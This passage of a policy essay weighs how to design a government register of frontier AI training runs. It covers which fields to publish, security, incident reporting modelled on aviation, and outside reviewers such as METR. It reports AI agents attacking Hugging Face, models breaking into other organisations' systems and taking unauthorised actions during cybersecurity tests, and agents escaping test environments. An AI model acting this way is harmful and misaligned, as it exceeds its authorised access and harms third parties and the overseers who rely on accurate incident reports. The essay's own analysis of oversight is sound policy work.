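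| Internal use: staff use the model to help train its successor | Government, approved reviewers | Rivals learn how fast research is moving | Government and reviewers, with a public summary | McKernon and colleagues start at public deployment, so would miss it |
| Release: product name, date and registration number | Anyone | None beyond the release itself | Public | Belfield covers only the period before release |

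Internal use is the biggest gap in the 2024 proposal. Northgate could rely on its new model for three months, or for years, without registering it. Companies do use unreleased models internally. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a *Risk Report* in August 2026 that covers unreleased models as well as those on sale.

The promised tests are the easiest field to make public. Companies usually name their outside testers after a release anyway, and Belfield doubts that naming them earlier would put them at much greater risk. If Northgate promises six weeks of testing and allows two, anyone can see the difference, much as readers of a clinical trial register can see when a sponsor has changed its primary outcome.

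Officials can check some fields against one another, as Belfield suggests. If each of Northgate's chips can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and the run uses 40% of that capacity, 90 days of training will take about 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which fits the plan. If Northgate had reported 2 × 10²⁶ with the same chips and dates, the run would be using only 13% of capacity, and an official would have good reason to ask about the rest.

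A rival could do the same arithmetic if the government published the dates and the number of chips but kept the computation secret. Assuming that Northgate used 30% to 50% of its capacity, the rival would put the total between 4.7 and 7.8 × 10²⁶. An agency therefore has to decide on these fields together. It also gains little by hiding what people can see from outside. Belfield points out that satellite images can show a data centre's power supply, and that a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for frontier training.

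### Whether announcing a run would speed up a race

McKernon and colleagues worry that developers who can read one another's plans will rush to reach milestones first and neglect safety. Belfield accepts that rivals might change their release dates if they see those plans. But governments and the public once learned of a powerful new model only from the company's announcement, and Belfield argues that surprise can make governments overreact. With advance notice, government testers can reserve staff, cybersecurity agencies can help protect the training run, and schools and job centres can prepare.

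No government appears to have published companies' training plans, so there is no direct evidence on which effect is larger. In theory, the answer depends on what rivals would otherwise have believed. Suppose a rival thinks Northgate is equally likely to release its model in September or the following March. If the register shows September, the rival may cut its own testing to keep up, but if it shows March, the rival learns that it has six more months. Publication would be most dangerous if companies tend to underestimate one another's speed, and might calm them if they tend to overestimate it.

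Companies could also use public plans as advertising. Northgate might announce an ambitious run to impress investors or discourage a competitor, then postpone it. Officials would struggle to prove that the announcement was a lie, because companies also postpone runs they meant to carry out.

Publishing the plan when training ends avoids much of this. The public would learn of Northgate's run on 30 May, three months before the release, while testers and cybersecurity agencies would have known before it started. Rivals could still hurry their own releases, but they could no longer start a competing run in time. Developers also seem to have secrets more valuable than their dates. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, studied how fast Anthropic's research was advancing in 2026. Anthropic made it withhold evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks,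 according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

### Whether a secret register would attract thieves

Criminals have broken into confidential government filing systems before. In 2016 hackers stole unpublished earnings figures from the system American companies use to file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission later accused traders of making at least $4.1 million from the figures. In January 2024 an intruder got into an online tool that chemical plants had used to file their security plans with the US cybersecurity agency. The agency found no evidence that anyone had copied the plans, but could not rule out that the intruder had seen them.

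An AI register could hold descriptions of every leading developer's defences, so a single break-in could expose all of them to a spy. Hadfield and colleagues want the register to be highly secure, and McKernon and colleagues suggest following an international standard such as ISO/IEC 27001. Leaving out the most dangerous details would also limit the damage if the register were stolen. Officials could read each company's full security plan on its premises and enter only the level of protection in the register, for example on the five-level scale from the research organisation RAND that Belfield mentions.

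Publishing harmless fields also makes the register easier to secure, because nobody gains by stealing a list that is already online. The agency can then spend its security budget on the few fields that need protection.

### Whether an agency could read the filings

FinCEN took years to start checking whether title insurers were complying with its property orders, so a confidential AI register could easily go unread too. McKernon and colleagues want the government to run the register itself, so that officials learn the subject and work closely with those who write AI policy. They warn against outsourcing, citing Boeing, which certified parts of its own aircraft for the regulator before a series of failures.

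METR's study gives a rough idea of the work involved. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. That is about 27 weeks of one person's time. The Commerce Department expected its abandoned 2024 rule to cover no more than about 15 companies, and reviewing that many in the same way each year would take about nine full-time staff.

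Nine people is a small office for a government, but METR was mainly answering one question, about the speed of research. Reviewers of a register would also face questions about security, biology and cyberattacks. Few people know enough about frontier training to judge the answers, and many of them work for the companies that would be filing. A clerk or a short program can still do simple checks, such as finding missed deadlines or inconsistent plans, and pass any problems to a specialist.

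### Whether confidentiality brings candid incident reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Washington after its crew misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year, but it recognised that pilots might not confide in an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began receiving the reports instead. NASA removes identifying details, then adds many of the reports to a public database. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents.

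Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent NASA more than a million safety reports, so people will evidently use such a system. But it offers them both confidentiality and a waived penalty, and we can't tell from the number of reports which matters more. We also don't know how many incidents go unreported.

Frontier developers would be harder to disguise than pilots, because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots and only a handful of leading AI companies. If an official report had described "an unnamed developer" whose agents attacked Hugging Face, most people in the industry could have guessed which one it was. Employees would be easier to protect, because a large company has thousands of them. A channel like NASA's may therefore work better for staff than for companies.

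Some developers already publish embarrassing facts without this protection. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi (2026) discusses an episode from Anthropic's August report in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. The company also disclosed that a gap in one of its misuse filters had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). But California alleges that OpenAI published only about a third of the losses of control it knew of, so a register can't rely on every company to volunteer such facts.

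A company also has to know about an incident before it can disclose it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 records of its models' activity, but that search missed some tests that also had internet access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that staff found the missing records in August while gathering material for METR, and discovered a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The prospect of an outside reader seems to have led the company to an incident that its own search had missed, though this is only one case.

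Governments can also publish incidents they witness. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test. Anthropic published its own investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in October. Being named in public did not stop the company from discussing what had gone wrong, although it would have been hard to stay silent about an incident the government had already described.

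An AI register could treat near misses and accidents differently, as aviation does. If an agent escapes its test environment but harms nobody, the company could report it in confidence and receive a lower penalty if it reports promptly. If the agent breaks into someone else's system, the victims need to know at once. Other developers and the public could read an account after the victims have repaired the damage.

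### Publishing violations but not filings

An agency could keep the filings confidential and publish only the names of companies that break the rules. The best evidence that this can work comes from OSHA's press releases, which Johnson found reduced both violations and injuries at other workplaces.

In slides from 2022, Johnson suggests that an agency should name only offenders because the media are more likely to notice and other employers will start to worry about their own reputations. Naming offenders is also cheap and requires no new safety rules. An AI agency could announce that Northgate had reported an incident 20 days late, or had given its testers two weeks instead of six. It would not have to release either document, so rivals would learn almost nothing they could copy.

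The effect might be weaker for AI. OSHA's inspectors visited workplaces and found violations themselves, whereas an agency that only reads companies' own reports will find fewer. The releases also relied on pressure from workers. According to an American Economic Association summary of the study, weaker unions and struggling local newspapers may have reduced the effect since then, though workers can now use social media to publicise bad practices. AI researchers rarely have unions, but the best can easily find another job, which may give them similar influence, although nobody seems to have tested this.

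A list of violations also leaves out dangers that break no rule. The attack on Hugging Face fell below California's reporting threshold, so publishing only violations of reporting rules would have revealed nothing about it.

### An outside reviewer who can read more

The government could let an independent reviewer read the full filing and publish a judgement. METR has tested this arrangement with Anthropic, whose public risk report omits some of the internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes read the internal version for METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of the company's safeguards.

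Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested because of examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. People who read only the public version would have overestimated the monitoring and had no way to find out, like the doctors who read about antidepressants only in journals. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it did neither. Its comments led only to minor changes that didn't affect the conclusions.

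Reviewers can also catch a summary that is accurate but misleading. The public risk report said AI had sped up Anthropic's research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

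The difference might affect a safety decision. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Reviews can also lead a company to correct its public account. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version.

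Giving reviewers more access doesn't always make the published report more informative. Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, which relied on a single internal document. For the longer study in November, METR saw much more, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. The company said it did so to avoid helping other developers. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind that figure.

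METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. That is a useful minimum for any register with outside reviewers, because readers can at least tell a complete account from one with important gaps. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot review of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a similar statement, so the practice can work across several companies.

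The reviewer's independence is a harder problem. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company should give outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, though a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) objects that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

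The November study supports some of these concerns. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities research. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

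A law could make reviewers more independent by giving them a right of access that the company can't withdraw, and by listing the only grounds on which the company may redact their findings. The law could also have the government choose and pay the reviewers. Even then, the government would have to recruit from a small field, and many of the qualified people have worked for an AI company or may want to.
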